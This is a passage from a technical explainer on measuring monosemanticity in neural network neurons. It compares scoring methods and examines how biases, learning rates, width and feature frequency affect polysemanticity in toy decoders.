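where the maximum and the sum run over all 512 probes. A neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1. A neuron that responds equally to *m* features scores 1/*m*, so an equal response to all 512 gives 0.002. When the responses are unequal, 1/*r* is a lower bound on the number of features involved. Many faint responses lower the score as much as one strong one. A neuron that responds with 0.6 to one feature and 0.001 to each of the other 511 scores 0.54, the same as a neuron with just two responses, of 0.6 and 0.511.

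The constant δ = 10⁻¹⁰ prevents division by zero when a neuron responds to no probe. Such a neuron scores 0 and counts as not monosemantic, although it isn't polysemantic either.

Taking max(0, *h*ⱼ) affects the score for a GeLU but not for a ReLU. A GeLU neuron with a bias of −1 outputs about −0.16 when no feature is present, and 511 such values would add −81 to the sum. Replacing them with 0 is reasonable, but it hides some real effects. A feature that raises this neuron's input from −1 to −0.1 changes its output from −0.16 to −0.05, but both outputs become 0, so the score doesn't include this response.

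In the absolute-value task, some neurons respond only to negative values, so Jermyn and colleagues probe each feature at both +1 and −1 and add the two responses. Probing only at +1 would give a score of 0 to a neuron that computes ReLU(−*s*) for a signed feature *s*. It would also give a score of 1 to a neuron that responds to positive values of one feature and negative values of another. Adding the responses correctly gives that neuron 0.5 if its responses to the two features are equal.

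Jermyn and colleagues generally call a neuron monosemantic if *r* exceeds 0.999. This is strict, because the neuron's other responses must total no more than about a thousandth of its largest response. A neuron with responses of 0.6 and 0.001, for example, scores 0.998 and fails. They acknowledge that the cut-off is arbitrary. In the trained network whose scores they plot, many neurons score almost exactly 1, so a slightly different cut-off would still count them as monosemantic.

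They summarise a whole network by the share of its neurons that are monosemantic and by the number of monosemantic neurons per feature. Having many unused neurons in the layer lowers the share but does not affect the number per feature. The number per feature is an average, so it can be about one even when some features have no monosemantic neuron. In one decoder with 1,024 neurons, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two and four had none. This makes 513 monosemantic neurons, which is 50% of the layer and slightly more than one per feature. The four features with none had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999, which would have counted as monosemantic with a cut-off of 0.9.

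### What the probes miss

The single-feature probes are unusual inputs for these networks. At the default setting, only about one training example in 390 has exactly one active feature. A neuron can also pass all the single-feature tests and still respond to combinations of other features.

A neuron might have weights of 1, 0.3 and 0.3 on three features and a bias of −0.4. The first feature alone gives a response of 0.6. Either of the others alone gives ReLU(0.3 − 0.4) = 0, so the neuron scores 1 (ignoring δ). But if the two minor features occur together at full strength, their weights sum to 0.6 and the neuron responds with 0.2. A minor feature also raises the response from 0.6 to 0.9 when it occurs with the main one.

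This hardly matters with only three features. If each is active with probability 1/64, the two minor features by themselves make the neuron fire about once in 18,000 inputs, while the main feature alone does so about once in 107.

The ReLU decoder that Shi and colleagues analyzed for two features in one dimension has the same weakness, because it fails only when both features are active.

The score also leaves out suppression. When the earlier two-neuron layer was rotated by 45 degrees, its first neuron received (*f*₁ − *f*₂)/√2 and its second received (*f*₁ + *f*₂)/√2, so both inputs depended equally strongly on the two features. With a ReLU and no bias, the first neuron responds with 0.71 to the first feature alone and 0 to the second alone. It therefore passes the test with a score of 1, even though the second feature can completely cancel its response to the first. The second neuron responds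 equally to each feature and fails with a score of 0.5.

### How the bias produces a high score

Elhage and colleagues could call a neuron polysemantic if it had more than one sizeable weight. By that test, every neuron in the compressed tasks of Jermyn and colleagues would count as polysemantic. Each neuron has 64 input weights, and with random feature directions these can make its effective weight exactly zero on at most 63 features, so it has some weight on at least 449 of the 512.

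These unwanted weights are large enough to matter. Suppose that every feature direction has length 1 and the neuron points along its own feature's direction. Its weight on that feature is then 1, and its other weights are the overlaps calculated earlier, with a standard deviation of 0.125. Choosing the input weights to minimise the unwanted ones reduces the standard deviation only to about 0.117. The largest of the 511 unwanted weights is typically about 0.37. A neuron can therefore get a high score only if its threshold suppresses its responses to the other features.

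The following table gives values calculated from the formula, with this neuron's weights fixed and only the bias changing. Jermyn and colleagues do not report these values.

| Bias | Response to its own feature | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.35 |
| −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| −0.4 | 0.6 | exactly 1 for nearly four in five such neurons |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | exactly 1 for more than 99% of them |

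The neuron detects the same pattern in every row, but its score changes from one of the lowest possible to the highest. Even an untrained neuron can score 1 if its bias cancels its second-largest weight but not its largest. It then responds to exactly one probe, however small the difference between those two weights.

Positive biases lower the score in a similar way. In an uncompressed task, a neuron might have a weight of 1 on one feature and 0 on the other 511. With a bias of 0.1, it would respond with 1.1 to its own feature and 0.1 to every other probe. Its score would be 0.02, although only one feature affects it. Subtracting its response to an empty input from its response to each probe would raise the score to 1.

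The link between negative bias and monosemanticity is thus partly built into the measure. With 512 random directions in 64 dimensions, a neuron practically cannot score above 0.999 without a negative bias, so the score almost guarantees Jermyn and colleagues' finding that their monosemantic neurons have negative biases. A negative bias is not sufficient for a high score, since a neuron with weights of 1 on two features and a bias of −0.4 scores at most 0.5. The score also doesn't determine whether training will produce monosemantic neurons or how many features will have one, so those remain experimental questions.

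A score of 1 also doesn't mean that the neuron fires mainly for its own feature. Suppose a layer has one neuron per feature, each pointing along its feature's direction with a bias of −0.4. The threshold is then only about two standard deviations of the interference calculated earlier for the default inputs. On an average input, about five neurons fire with their features present and about 13 with their features absent, so a neuron's feature is missing more than two-thirds of the times it fires, even if its score is exactly 1. These false responses are mostly weak, though, and roughly three-quarters of a neuron's squared activation comes from inputs that contain its feature.

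A trained network may suppress some of this noise by combining several neurons at the output, so these figures describe single neurons, not the whole network's accuracy. A neuron with a low score can still be understandable, since Jermyn and colleagues could explain some of their most polysemantic neurons.

### Capacity, which scores features

An older measure starts from the feature and asks how much of the layer it has to itself. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature *i* as

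*C*ᵢ = (**w**ᵢ · **w**ᵢ)² / Σ (**w**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ)²,

where **w**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* in the layer and the sum runs over all features, including *i* itself. The result is 1 if a feature's direction is at right angles to all the others, and it falls towards 0 as the overlaps grow. Elhage and colleagues call the same quantity feature dimensionality, although they write the formula differently. Two features that point in exactly opposite directions have half a dimension each. Three features in a plane, with 120 degrees between their directions, have two-thirds each. The capacities of all the features can never add up to more than the number of dimensions.

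Computing capacity requires a list of the features and their directions, but no activations. Capacity doesn't depend on the bias or the nonlinearity, and rotating the layer doesn't change it. Both features in the rotated two-neuron layer therefore have a capacity of 1, but we can't tell from this whether either neuron is monosemantic.

For the same reason, capacity can't replace *r* in the compressed tasks. The random projection confines all 512 feature directions to 64 dimensions, and multiplying by *L*₁ can't add dimensions. The hidden layer's total capacity before the ReLU is therefore at most 64, or an average of at most one-eighth per feature. In a layer of 1,024 neurons, this limit is the same whether all of the neurons are monosemantic or none are.

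Scherlis and colleagues designed the measure to work out when features should share dimensions. Their model squares its hidden values instead of applying a ReLU, and its target is a weighted sum of the squared features. In this model, the benefit of giving a feature more capacity depends only on that feature's own capacity and the length of its direction. The best solution gives each of the most important features a full dimension and leaves out the least important. Features in between may share dimensions.

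Sharing reduces the loss only if the kurtosis of the features exceeds 3. Kurtosis measures how much of a variable's variation comes from rare, large values, and it equals 3 for a normal distribution. A feature that is active with probability ε, and uniform between −1 and 1 when active, has a kurtosis of 1.8/ε, which exceeds 3 when ε is below 0.6. This exact threshold is for the quadratic model and may not apply to a ReLU network.

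### Measuring on ordinary inputs

Measuring responses on the network's normal inputs avoids the artificial probes. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer on synthetic data from 25 clusters. The value the network had to predict depended on different directions in each cluster. They called a neuron specialised if its weights aligned closely with the directions that mattered for one cluster. They scored each specialised neuron by dividing its average squared activation on its own cluster by the sum of its averages for all the clusters. A neuron that fires equally for all 25 clusters would score 0.04.

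The two tests often disagreed. Specialised ReLU neurons had an average score of 0.65, and about a third of them received half or less of their activation from their own cluster. Aligned weights don't guarantee selective firing, even in a task with 60 input dimensions for 25 clusters. The score includes responses to realistic inputs, which *r* leaves out, but the experimenter must still know which cluster each input came from. It also assumes that every input belongs to only one cluster, whereas inputs in Jermyn and colleagues' tasks usually contain several features.

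### Substitutes for the list of features

For real models, researchers need a substitute for the known features, such as a set of labelled concepts. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) collects the distribution of a neuron's activations for each label, such as the topic of a news article. It measures how much these distributions differ using the Jensen–Shannon distance, scaled so that 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. On 14 categories of encyclopedia entries, the neurons of the language model Gemma-2-2B averaged 0.405, and the units of two sparse autoencoders averaged 0.621 and 0.680.

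This score differs from *r* in what it counts as monosemantic. Suppose a neuron always fires at about 0.2 for one concept and at about 0.8 for another. Its separability would be 1 because the two distributions do not overlap, but its *r* would be 0.8. Fereidouni and colleagues argue that such a neuron may still count as monosemantic because its activation reveals which concept is present. That standard suits their purpose of suppressing one concept without disturbing others. It is weaker if the aim is to give each neuron a single label, and it fails when concepts vary in strength, because a value of 0.2 could then come from the first concept at full strength or the second at a quarter of its strength.

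The formula also gives surprisingly low scores to very selective neurons. If a neuron fires for one of 14 categories and outputs zero for the rest, 13 of its 14 distributions are identical, and it scores only 0.31. Fereidouni and colleagues avoid this by assigning a score of 1 whenever all of a neuron's activations come from a single concept. Read strictly, this rule no longer applies if the neuron fires on even one input from a second category, and its score drops back to about 0.31.

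A second option is to compare the inputs that activate a neuron. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) does this with a MonoSemanticity score, which is the average similarity between pairs of images, as measured by a separate image model. Pairs count for more when both images activate the neuron strongly. In a study with 71 users, people's choice of the more focused of two sets of images matched the score in 79% of cases. Agreement was 56% when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1, compared with 94% when they differed by more than 0.8.

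The formula printed by Pach and colleagues divides by the number of pairs, so a neuron that fired on 1% of images would score close to 0, however similar those images were. In *MonoLoss*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead divide by the total weight of the pairs, which gives a weighted average. They also found a way to compute it without comparing every pair, so they could reward high scores during training. In some cases, this greatly increased the share of a unit's images that belonged to a single class. This is an encouraging independent check, because the reward doesn't use the class labels.

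The similarity of two inputs is an imperfect measure of whether they share a feature. If we compared toy inputs by the cosine similarity of their feature lists, a neuron that fired only for one feature would score about 0.2, because each input also contains several unrelated features. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) identifies the same problem in a real application, where a neuron can have a clear and consistent label but score low because its items are spread across the embedding space.

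*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) uses the sparse autoencoder's own units, instead of an outside model, to measure how similar inputs are. Two inputs count as similar if they activate many of the same units. This requires no labels, but each unit's score depends on the other units, and therefore on how well the autoencoder as a whole has separated the features.

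The earlier neuron with weights 1, 0.3 and 0.3 shows how much the choice of measure matters. The table gives its calculated results with and without the threshold.

| Measure | What the researcher needs | Bias −0.4 | Bias 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | a list of features and the ability to activate each alone | 1 | 0.63 |
| Capacity of the main feature, treating the neuron as a whole layer | the weight on every feature | 0.85 | 0.85 |
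| Share of squared activation from inputs with the main feature | the features present in each ordinary input | above 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Concept separability, with one feature per input | a label for each input | 1 | 0.56 |
| Similarity of activating inputs | a measure of similarity | depends on the inputs' other contents | depends on the inputs' other contents |

With any of the substitutes, researchers still have to decide what counts as one feature. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) points out that judgements about real neurons depend on the inputs, the evaluation procedure and how finely the researcher divides concepts.

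A neuron can also look more selective than it is if only its strongest activations are counted. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues show a unit whose strongest activations all come from images of polar bears and ice, while its weaker ones include sports and food. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tested a common proxy for monosemanticity that combines an autoencoder's reconstruction error, sparsity and share of dead units. The proxy's rank correlation with monosemanticity was 0.71 among the strongest activations, but 0.36 over the full range. The score *r* is less exposed to the error of overlooking weak activations because it includes every feature's response.

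## What trained networks scored, and what changed the score

Two decoders can be equally accurate but have very different neurons. Jermyn and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 neurons on the default inputs, starting from small random biases centred on zero, and varied only the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Higher learning rates produced many more monosemantic neurons. The researchers describe the final losses as the same, although in one figure caption they report slightly lower losses at higher learning rates.

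The highest learning rate produced the network described earlier, in which 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to most of the features. A neuron that only corrected the interference between two features would respond to just a few, so these neurons probably have some other role. Jermyn and colleagues tried reordering the neurons and features to expose a pattern, comparing the neurons' responses, and holding individual neurons fixed, but could not work out the algorithm these networks used.

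Biases cleanly separated the monosemantic neurons, which had moderately negative biases, from the most polysemantic ones, which had moderately positive biases. A group in between had small biases and small weights, and contributed little to the output.

A loss basin is a region of weight space around one solution, into which training can settle. Jermyn and colleagues believe, though only weakly, that the monosemantic and polysemantic networks lie in different basins. In these runs, the number of monosemantic neurons mostly stopped changing after the loss leveled off. If a path of equally good networks connected the two kinds, continued training should have pushed networks along it and kept changing that number.

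This is indirect evidence. The runs used a schedule that lowers the learning rate towards zero, and small steps would slow any drift along such a path. A more direct test would match up the neurons of two trained networks and measure the loss at points between the networks. The runs also don't seem to have been repeated with different random seeds, so it is hard to say how much of the variation between them is due to chance.

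### Starting with negative biases

If monosemantic neurons have negative biases, starting the biases there might lead training to a monosemantic solution. Jermyn and colleagues tested this with a three-step procedure:

1. They subtract 1 from every initial bias. Almost no input can then make a neuron fire, so the network outputs zero. A silent ReLU also passes back no gradient (the signal that tells training how to change each weight), so training on the task stalls.
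2. They apply weight decay to the biases alone, which moves each bias a little closer to zero at every step. Eventually some neurons begin to fire, and ordinary training takes over.
3. They switch the decay off for the second half of training, so that the network settles into a minimum of the original loss.

The paper doesn't explain in detail why this favours monosemantic neurons. One plausible reason is that a neuron close to its threshold learns only from the few inputs that make it fire, so it can specialise in a feature those inputs share.

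The procedure produced highly monosemantic decoders even at very low learning rates, with losses comparable to those of the earlier runs. Its main benefit is reliability, since the best of the earlier runs already had about one monosemantic neuron per feature. Part of the link between bias and monosemanticity comes from the score, because a neuron without a threshold can hardly pass it. But the procedure does not force the final biases to be negative. Training could have made them positive again, especially once the decay was off, but for most neurons it did not.

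The starting bias has to be large compared with the inputs that an untrained neuron receives. Jermyn and colleagues estimate that these inputs are typically on the order of √ε, which is 0.125 at the default setting. If every feature direction has length 1, as in the earlier calculations, the typical size is about 0.20. Either way, a bias of −1 is low enough to silence nearly every neuron.

They then varied the starting bias at five feature frequencies ε between 1/256 and 1/16, for which −√ε runs from about −0.06 to −0.25. When the starting bias was below −√ε, between 30% and 50% of the neurons became monosemantic, or 0.6 to 1 monosemantic neurons per feature, and the exact bias made little difference. When the starting bias was closer to zero, the number of monosemantic neurons fell rapidly.

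Some polysemantic neurons remained in every network. With 64 input dimensions, each network had 65 neurons with positive biases, whatever the learning rate. With 32 dimensions there were 33, and with 128 there were 130, counting neurons with a bias above 0.05. Together these neurons act almost as a linear map, which is why their number grows with the input dimension. The network with the highest learning rate also had a group of neurons with large negative biases that rarely fired, even when several features were active.

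### A penalty on activity

The more standard way to encourage selective neurons is L1 regularisation, which adds a multiple of the sum of the neurons' absolute activations to the loss. Every nonzero activation then increases the loss, so training favours solutions in which few neurons fire.

Jermyn and colleagues compared several strengths of this L1 penalty with their own procedure, which starts the biases negative. Their procedure produced about as many monosemantic neurons as the best L1 run, with a comparable or slightly lower task loss. The penalty harmed the decoding when it was too strong and left the neurons more polysemantic when it was too weak. Their procedure instead requires tuning how quickly the biases decay. If they decay too quickly, the network becomes more polysemantic, and if they decay too slowly, training takes a long time.

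The L1 penalty changes which solutions have a low loss, whereas the negative start changes only which of the existing solutions training reaches. A network can reduce the penalty without becoming more selective, by shrinking all its activations and enlarging the output weights to compensate. An experimenter has to limit the output weights to prevent this, and the paper does not mention such a limit.

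The initial mean bias for the L1 runs in this comparison is also unclear, because the text gives it as zero but the table of training settings lists −1. If the table is right, the L1 networks also benefited from the negative start, so the experiment doesn't show what the penalty achieves by itself.

### Unequal frequencies and other activation functions

When feature frequencies followed the power law, higher learning rates again gave more monosemantic neurons, and a negative start again worked across learning rates. With these frequencies, though, the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising after the loss had visibly stopped falling. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that the network was still learning the rarest features, which appear too seldom to affect the loss much. An experimenter who stopped training when the loss levelled off would therefore undercount the monosemantic neurons.

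With a ReLU, the exact starting bias hardly matters once it is low enough, but with a GeLU the number of monosemantic neurons peaked sharply at a starting bias of about −1. This is slightly below −0.75, the approximate input at which a GeLU's output is lowest. For the GeLU, the initial weights also had to be small, so that a neuron's inputs at the start of training were small compared with the bias. A ReLU has no preferred scale, because multiplying its input by a positive constant multiplies its output by the same constant.

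Jermyn and colleagues also tried SoLU, an activation function that makes the neurons in a layer compete. It behaved so differently from the others that they stopped the experiments without clear results. The claim that the findings hold for a variety of activation functions is therefore based on two functions.

Direct replications of these tasks are hard to find, but Abedsoltan and colleagues ran a related comparison of activation functions. They trained networks with 4,096 neurons on the 25-cluster task described earlier, then measured how many active neurons specialised in one cluster and how selectively those neurons fired for it. They tested ReLU, GeLU and two gated units, ReGLU and SwiGLU, which pass one weighted sum of the input through a nonlinearity and multiply the result by a second weighted sum.

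| Activation | Active neurons | Share of active neurons that specialised | Average score of specialised neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 0.65 |
| GeLU | 431 | 78% | 0.44 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 0.95 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 0.67 |

These figures are averages over three runs, which varied little. When Abedsoltan and colleagues randomised the direction of each neuron's weights, almost none counted as specialised, so chance does not explain the result. The GeLU network had the largest share of specialised neurons, but they were the least selective. The ReGLU units were by far the most selective, probably because a closed gate sets the whole product to zero. These results are good independent evidence that ordinary training can produce selective neurons, and that the activation function strongly affects how selective they are.

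### More neurons

All the decoders so far had two neurons per feature. Jermyn and colleagues also trained networks of different widths, once with biases starting around zero and once around −1. At each width, starting around −1 produced more monosemantic neurons. The table shows that the effect on the loss depended on the width. Its middle column is a calculated upper limit that does not appear in the paper.

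| Neurons | Most variance any network of this width can explain | Loss after a negative start, compared with a zero start |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | 3% to 25% | indistinguishable |
| 256 to 512 | 50% to 100% | slightly higher |
| more than 512 | no limit from width | lower |

A network with *k* neurons can explain at most *k*/512 of the variance in the features. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed pattern to the output, so the output can vary in at most *k* of its 512 dimensions. Because the features are independent and equally variable, each dimension accounts for 1/512 of their variance.

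Jermyn and colleagues claim that, at least for the decoder, networks can become more monosemantic without increasing the loss, even with fewer neurons than features. Their results support this only up to 128 neurons. At 256 and 384 neurons, still fewer than the 512 features, the more monosemantic networks did slightly worse. The equal losses in the narrowest networks are also weak evidence, because a network with 16 neurons leaves at least 97% of the variance unexplained however it uses them, so one solution can't beat another by much.

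For both starts, the loss fell as the networks became wider and levelled off once there were more neurons than features. Jermyn and colleagues suggest, though they hold this view only weakly, that monosemantic representations are more natural for the task when there are enough neurons, and that polysemanticity compensates for having too few. The output limit could also partly explain the pattern, because it too disappears at exactly 512 neurons, and it doesn't depend on what each neuron responds to. The re-projector could help tell the two explanations apart, since it has 512 features but only 64 outputs. If its loss still levelled off at around 512 neurons, the number of features would be the likely reason. But the reported re-projector runs varied only the learning rate, not the number of neurons.

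The number of monosemantic neurons kept rising with width, but their share of the layer peaked at one neuron per feature. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that more training would have raised the share in the widest networks. Batch size also complicates the trend. A network with *k* neurons trained on 2²³/*k* examples per step, so one with 256 neurons saw four times as many per step as one with 1,024. Wider networks therefore had noisier updates, which may have affected which solution training reached. The difference in batch size does not affect the comparison between the two starts at a given width.

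A wider layer takes more computation to run, since doubling the number of neurons doubles the number of weights. Jermyn and colleagues tried to offset this by leaving out the same randomly chosen connections throughout training. Leaving out even a modest number raised the loss so much that fully connected networks did better for the same amount of computation.

Part of the reason may be that a neuron needs all 64 inputs to distinguish features. If it has only 32, its typical response to another feature rises from 0.125 to about 0.18 of its response to its own. Random removal can also cut the connection between a neuron and the output for its feature. Choosing which connections to keep might work better than removing them at random.

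Researchers have not settled whether monosemanticity helps or hurts performance more generally. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability research, cites one group that improved a model's performance by reducing monosemanticity and another that found a positive correlation between monosemanticity and a model's capacity.

### More active features

The next set of runs varied the feature frequency ε while keeping 512 features, 64 dimensions, 1,024 neurons and a starting bias of −1. Monosemanticity peaked at a frequency of about 1/32, which gives 16 active features per input, and fell at higher and lower frequencies.

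The decline at lower frequencies was mostly a side effect of the training procedure. Rare features appear less often in training, so the network learns more slowly. The biases then decay most of the way to zero before the network has learned many features, and starting them negative no longer helps. Jermyn and colleagues tested four decay rates, the slowest 30 times slower than the fastest, and slower decay gave more monosemantic neurons at these lower frequencies. They expect that even slower decay and longer training would remove the decline entirely.

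The decline at higher frequencies has a more basic cause. As more features become active, the interference in each reading grows, and a threshold becomes less able to separate a real feature from a false one. The earlier formula gives the typical interference for a neuron that points along its feature's direction:

| Active features per input | ε | Typical interference | Monosemantic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
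| 8 | 1/64 | 0.20 | many |
| 16 | 1/32 | 0.29 | peak |
| 64 | 1/8 | 0.58 | declining |
| 128 | 1/4 | 0.82 | almost none |

An active feature has an average strength of 0.5. When 64 features are active, the interference is typically larger than that, so a single threshold is of little use.

Jermyn and colleagues summarise their results as holding up to ε = *d*/*N*, or 1/8 here. That is generous, because the decline began at a quarter of that frequency. It was gradual in the networks they examined near the boundary, where polysemantic neurons became more numerous and more active as monosemantic ones faded. The researchers did not vary the starting bias above ε = 1/16, so a lower one might have preserved some of the monosemantic neurons at high frequencies.

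### The re-projector and absolute values

With a negative start, the re-projector also learned roughly one monosemantic neuron per feature across a range of learning rates, although its targets don't identify individual features.

This is the most important result for the method, but it comes from a single batch of runs, all of which started with a bias of −1. The runs show that training can produce a monosemantic solution without feature labels when the experimenter steers it toward one, though they don't show how often this would happen from an ordinary initialization.

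On the absolute-value task, more monosemantic networks had lower losses, whereas on the decoder task losses were equal. A negative initial bias was also no longer enough to make networks monosemantic without a higher learning rate or slower bias decay. Several networks with biases that began at −1 ended up largely polysemantic.

Jermyn and colleagues suggest that the task takes longer to learn because it is more complicated, so the biases pass too quickly through the range where monosemantic neurons can form. The decay experiments support this, because slowing the decay while holding the learning rate constant produced more monosemantic neurons. Crowding may also contribute, since the decoder's monosemantic neurons began to decline at about this input density.

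A higher learning rate could lower the loss and make neurons more monosemantic without either effect causing the other. But there is reason to expect a connection. Neurons that stay in their linear range are of some use to the decoder but don't help compute absolute values, so neurons with positive biases are less useful for that task.

Training with very slow decay takes a lot of compute. As an alternative, Jermyn and colleagues tried a penalty that pulls biases towards a negative value throughout training. In preliminary runs, this produced networks that were more monosemantic than those whose biases started at zero, but they had not yet determined how strong the penalty should be.

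### Why neurons become polysemantic

A shortage of neurons can't explain every case of polysemantic neurons, because decoders with 1,024 neurons and 512 features also became polysemantic at low learning rates. The shortage is the usual explanation, and it fits the width experiments, but Scherlis and colleagues also treat it as only one of several causes.

For those networks, the path training takes is a better explanation. Changing the learning rate or the initial biases changed the neurons, even though the task, the width and the inputs stayed the same. This shows what affects the outcome, but it doesn't explain what the polysemantic neurons compute.

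Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, prove that this kind of path dependence occurs in a simpler case. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons without biases and learns a linear target, **θ** · **x**, from normally distributed inputs. Two neurons can fit this target perfectly, because ReLU(*t*) − ReLU(−*t*) = *t*, but only if one points along **θ** and the other along −**θ**.

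With four neurons, the network can split **θ** into two other directions, **u** and **v**, that add up to it:

**θ** · **x** = ReLU(**u** · **x**) − ReLU(−**u** · **x**) + ReLU(**v** · **x**) − ReLU(−**v** · **x**).

This also fits perfectly, although no neuron needs to point along **θ** or −**θ**. There are infinitely many such solutions. A network that starts at one stays there, because its error is zero on every input, so training doesn't change it.

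Tsikouras and colleagues prove that if the initial weights are small enough, ordinary stochastic gradient descent brings every neuron close to **θ** or −**θ** with high probability. While the weights are tiny, the network's output is nearly zero, so the error almost equals the target. On average, this error pulls each neuron towards **θ** or −**θ**, whatever its current direction. The part of its weights perpendicular to **θ** barely grows and soon becomes negligible. The initial weights also determine each neuron's share of the work.

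The proof shows that the loss need not determine what individual neurons represent. It doesn't cover the toy tasks, because its setting has a single target direction and no sparse features that could compete for a neuron.

### Chance collisions

Two features can also end up on the same neuron by accident. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) showed in *Incidental polysemanticity* that this can happen even when there are many more neurons than features. They trained networks with 256 to 4,096 hidden units to reproduce 256 features. The networks used the same weights for encoding and decoding, had a ReLU only on their outputs, and had no biases. Each input contained exactly one feature, at strength 1, and an L1 penalty discouraged hidden activity.

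At first, every feature has a small random weight on every hidden unit. Training increases each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty reduces all of them by the same amount. Larger weights therefore grow and smaller ones disappear, until each feature has only one unit left, usually the one where its initial weight was largest.

The probability that two given features favour the same one of *k* units is 1/*k*. What happens next depends on the signs of their weights. If the signs match, each feature produces a false signal in the other's output, and training removes at least one of them from the unit. If the signs are opposite, the false signal is negative, and the output ReLU turns it into zero. The features can then share the unit at no cost. Half of all collisions are of this second kind, so the expected number of shared units is

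*N*(*N* − 1)/2 × 1/*k* × 1/2 ≈ *N*²/(4*k*).

With 256 features, the formula gives about 64 shared units out of 256, and still about 4 out of 4,096. The experimental results closely matched the formula.

Under this mechanism, adding neurons is an inefficient remedy. With 512 features, a network needs about 65,000 neurons before the expected number of shared neurons falls to one. Lecomte and colleagues suggest instead replacing a shared neuron with two copies, halving their output weights, adding some noise and continuing to train, hoping each copy will keep one feature. They did not report a test of this.

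The formula nearly matches the result for Jermyn and colleagues' decoder, but only by coincidence. For 512 features and 1,024 neurons, it predicts 64 shared units, and they found 65 polysemantic neurons. That number changed to 33 and 130 when they changed the input dimension, which the formula does not include. Their polysemantic neurons also responded to most features rather than two.

The collisions could not work the same way in that decoder, because a hidden ReLU can't represent one feature as a positive value and another as a negative one. The score would not detect such collisions either, because its formula ignores negative responses. For example, a unit that outputs 1 for one feature and −1 for another would score 1.

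One reader of the post argued that the result probably depends on features never occurring together. When two features share a unit with opposite signs and both are active, they cancel, and the network loses both. The reader predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features were independent and common enough to coincide. Lecomte replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, so he expected the effect to persist, but he agreed that someone should test it. His expectation is reasonable for rare features but less convincing for common ones.

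The same reader questioned whether the L1 penalty was necessary, since even without it, features that never occur together can share a unit without raising the loss. Lecomte answered that without the penalty, the hidden layer would have no privileged basis, because it has no nonlinearity. This is a fair defence of the design, but it means the experiment demonstrates collisions caused by a penalty, not by the nonlinearity that gives ordinary neurons their privileged basis.

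*What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a later workshop paper by Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), reports that noise in the neurons can also produce accidental sharing. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes a related hypothesis that noise such as dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) encourages a network to spread each feature over several neurons as a safeguard. Each neuron would then carry parts of several features, even if the layer had room to keep them apart.

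Any of these causes can make a neuron respond to several features, so, as Shi and colleagues point out, its responses alone aren't enough to tell which one did. In a toy task, the experimenter can change the network's width, its starting weights or how often features occur together, and see which change stops the neuron from responding to more than one feature.

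## What the scored neurons compute

A score shows which features a neuron responds to, but not how the network uses the response. Jermyn and colleagues examined this in their most monosemantic decoders. They split the hidden layer by the sign of the bias, which roughly separates the monosemantic neurons (negative bias) from the polysemantic ones (positive bias). The outputs of the two groups sum exactly to the network's output. The researchers then activated one feature at a time, raised its strength from 0 to 1, and plotted each group's contribution to that feature's output.

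### One neuron or two

In a network trained at the default frequency, ε = 1/64, the simplest case was a feature with one monosemantic neuron. The neuron contributes nothing until the feature's strength reaches about 0.4. Above that, its contribution rises linearly, approaching the true value but staying below it. A weak reading is probably interference, so ignoring it adds little error on average.

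This neuron's ReLU has only one bend, which suppresses weak readings. Above the bend, its output is a straight line, which will be too high at some strengths or too low at others.

With two neurons, the output can bend twice. It is zero up to about 0.4, rises steeply until about 0.8, and then follows the true value from slightly below. Jermyn and colleagues interpret this as a rough classification in which the feature is probably absent below the first bend and almost certainly present above the second, with the steep part connecting the two.

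If both neurons have a weight of 1 on the feature, their combined contribution to its output is

*v*₁ ReLU(*f* − 0.4) + *v*₂ ReLU(*f* − 0.8),

where *f* is the feature's strength and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are output weights. The slope is *v*₁ between the bends and *v*₁ + *v*₂ above the second. Since the output rises less steeply above 0.8, *v*₂ must be negative. The second neuron therefore responds only to its feature and lowers that feature's output. Both neurons can have a perfect monosemanticity score and the same label, although they have opposite effects.

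### Why the bends are where they are

Statisticians have long studied a similar problem, estimating a sequence that may be mostly zeros from readings with normally distributed noise. *Needles and straw in haystacks* (Johnstone and Silverman, 2004) uses a prior that gives each value some probability of being exactly zero and otherwise draws it from a continuous distribution. The median of the posterior, the value's distribution given the reading, is exactly zero when the reading is small. The posterior mean minimizes expected squared error, which is the decoder's loss, and it shrinks small readings heavily without making them exactly zero.

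We can apply the same reasoning to the decoder. Suppose a neuron's reading is the feature's strength plus normally distributed interference with a standard deviation of 0.20, the value calculated earlier for the default inputs. Before the reading, the odds that the feature is present are 1 to 63. A reading of 0.4 has a probability density of about 0.29 if the feature is absent and about 0.97 if it is present with a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The reading therefore multiplies the odds by 0.97/0.29, or about 3.4. The new odds are 3.4 to 63, which is a probability of about 5% that the feature is present.

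The table gives the results for other readings. The best output is the probability that the feature is present, multiplied by its average strength when present.

| Reading | Probability that the feature is present | Best output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | 0.003 |
| 0.4 | 5% | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 37% | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 94% | 0.69 |
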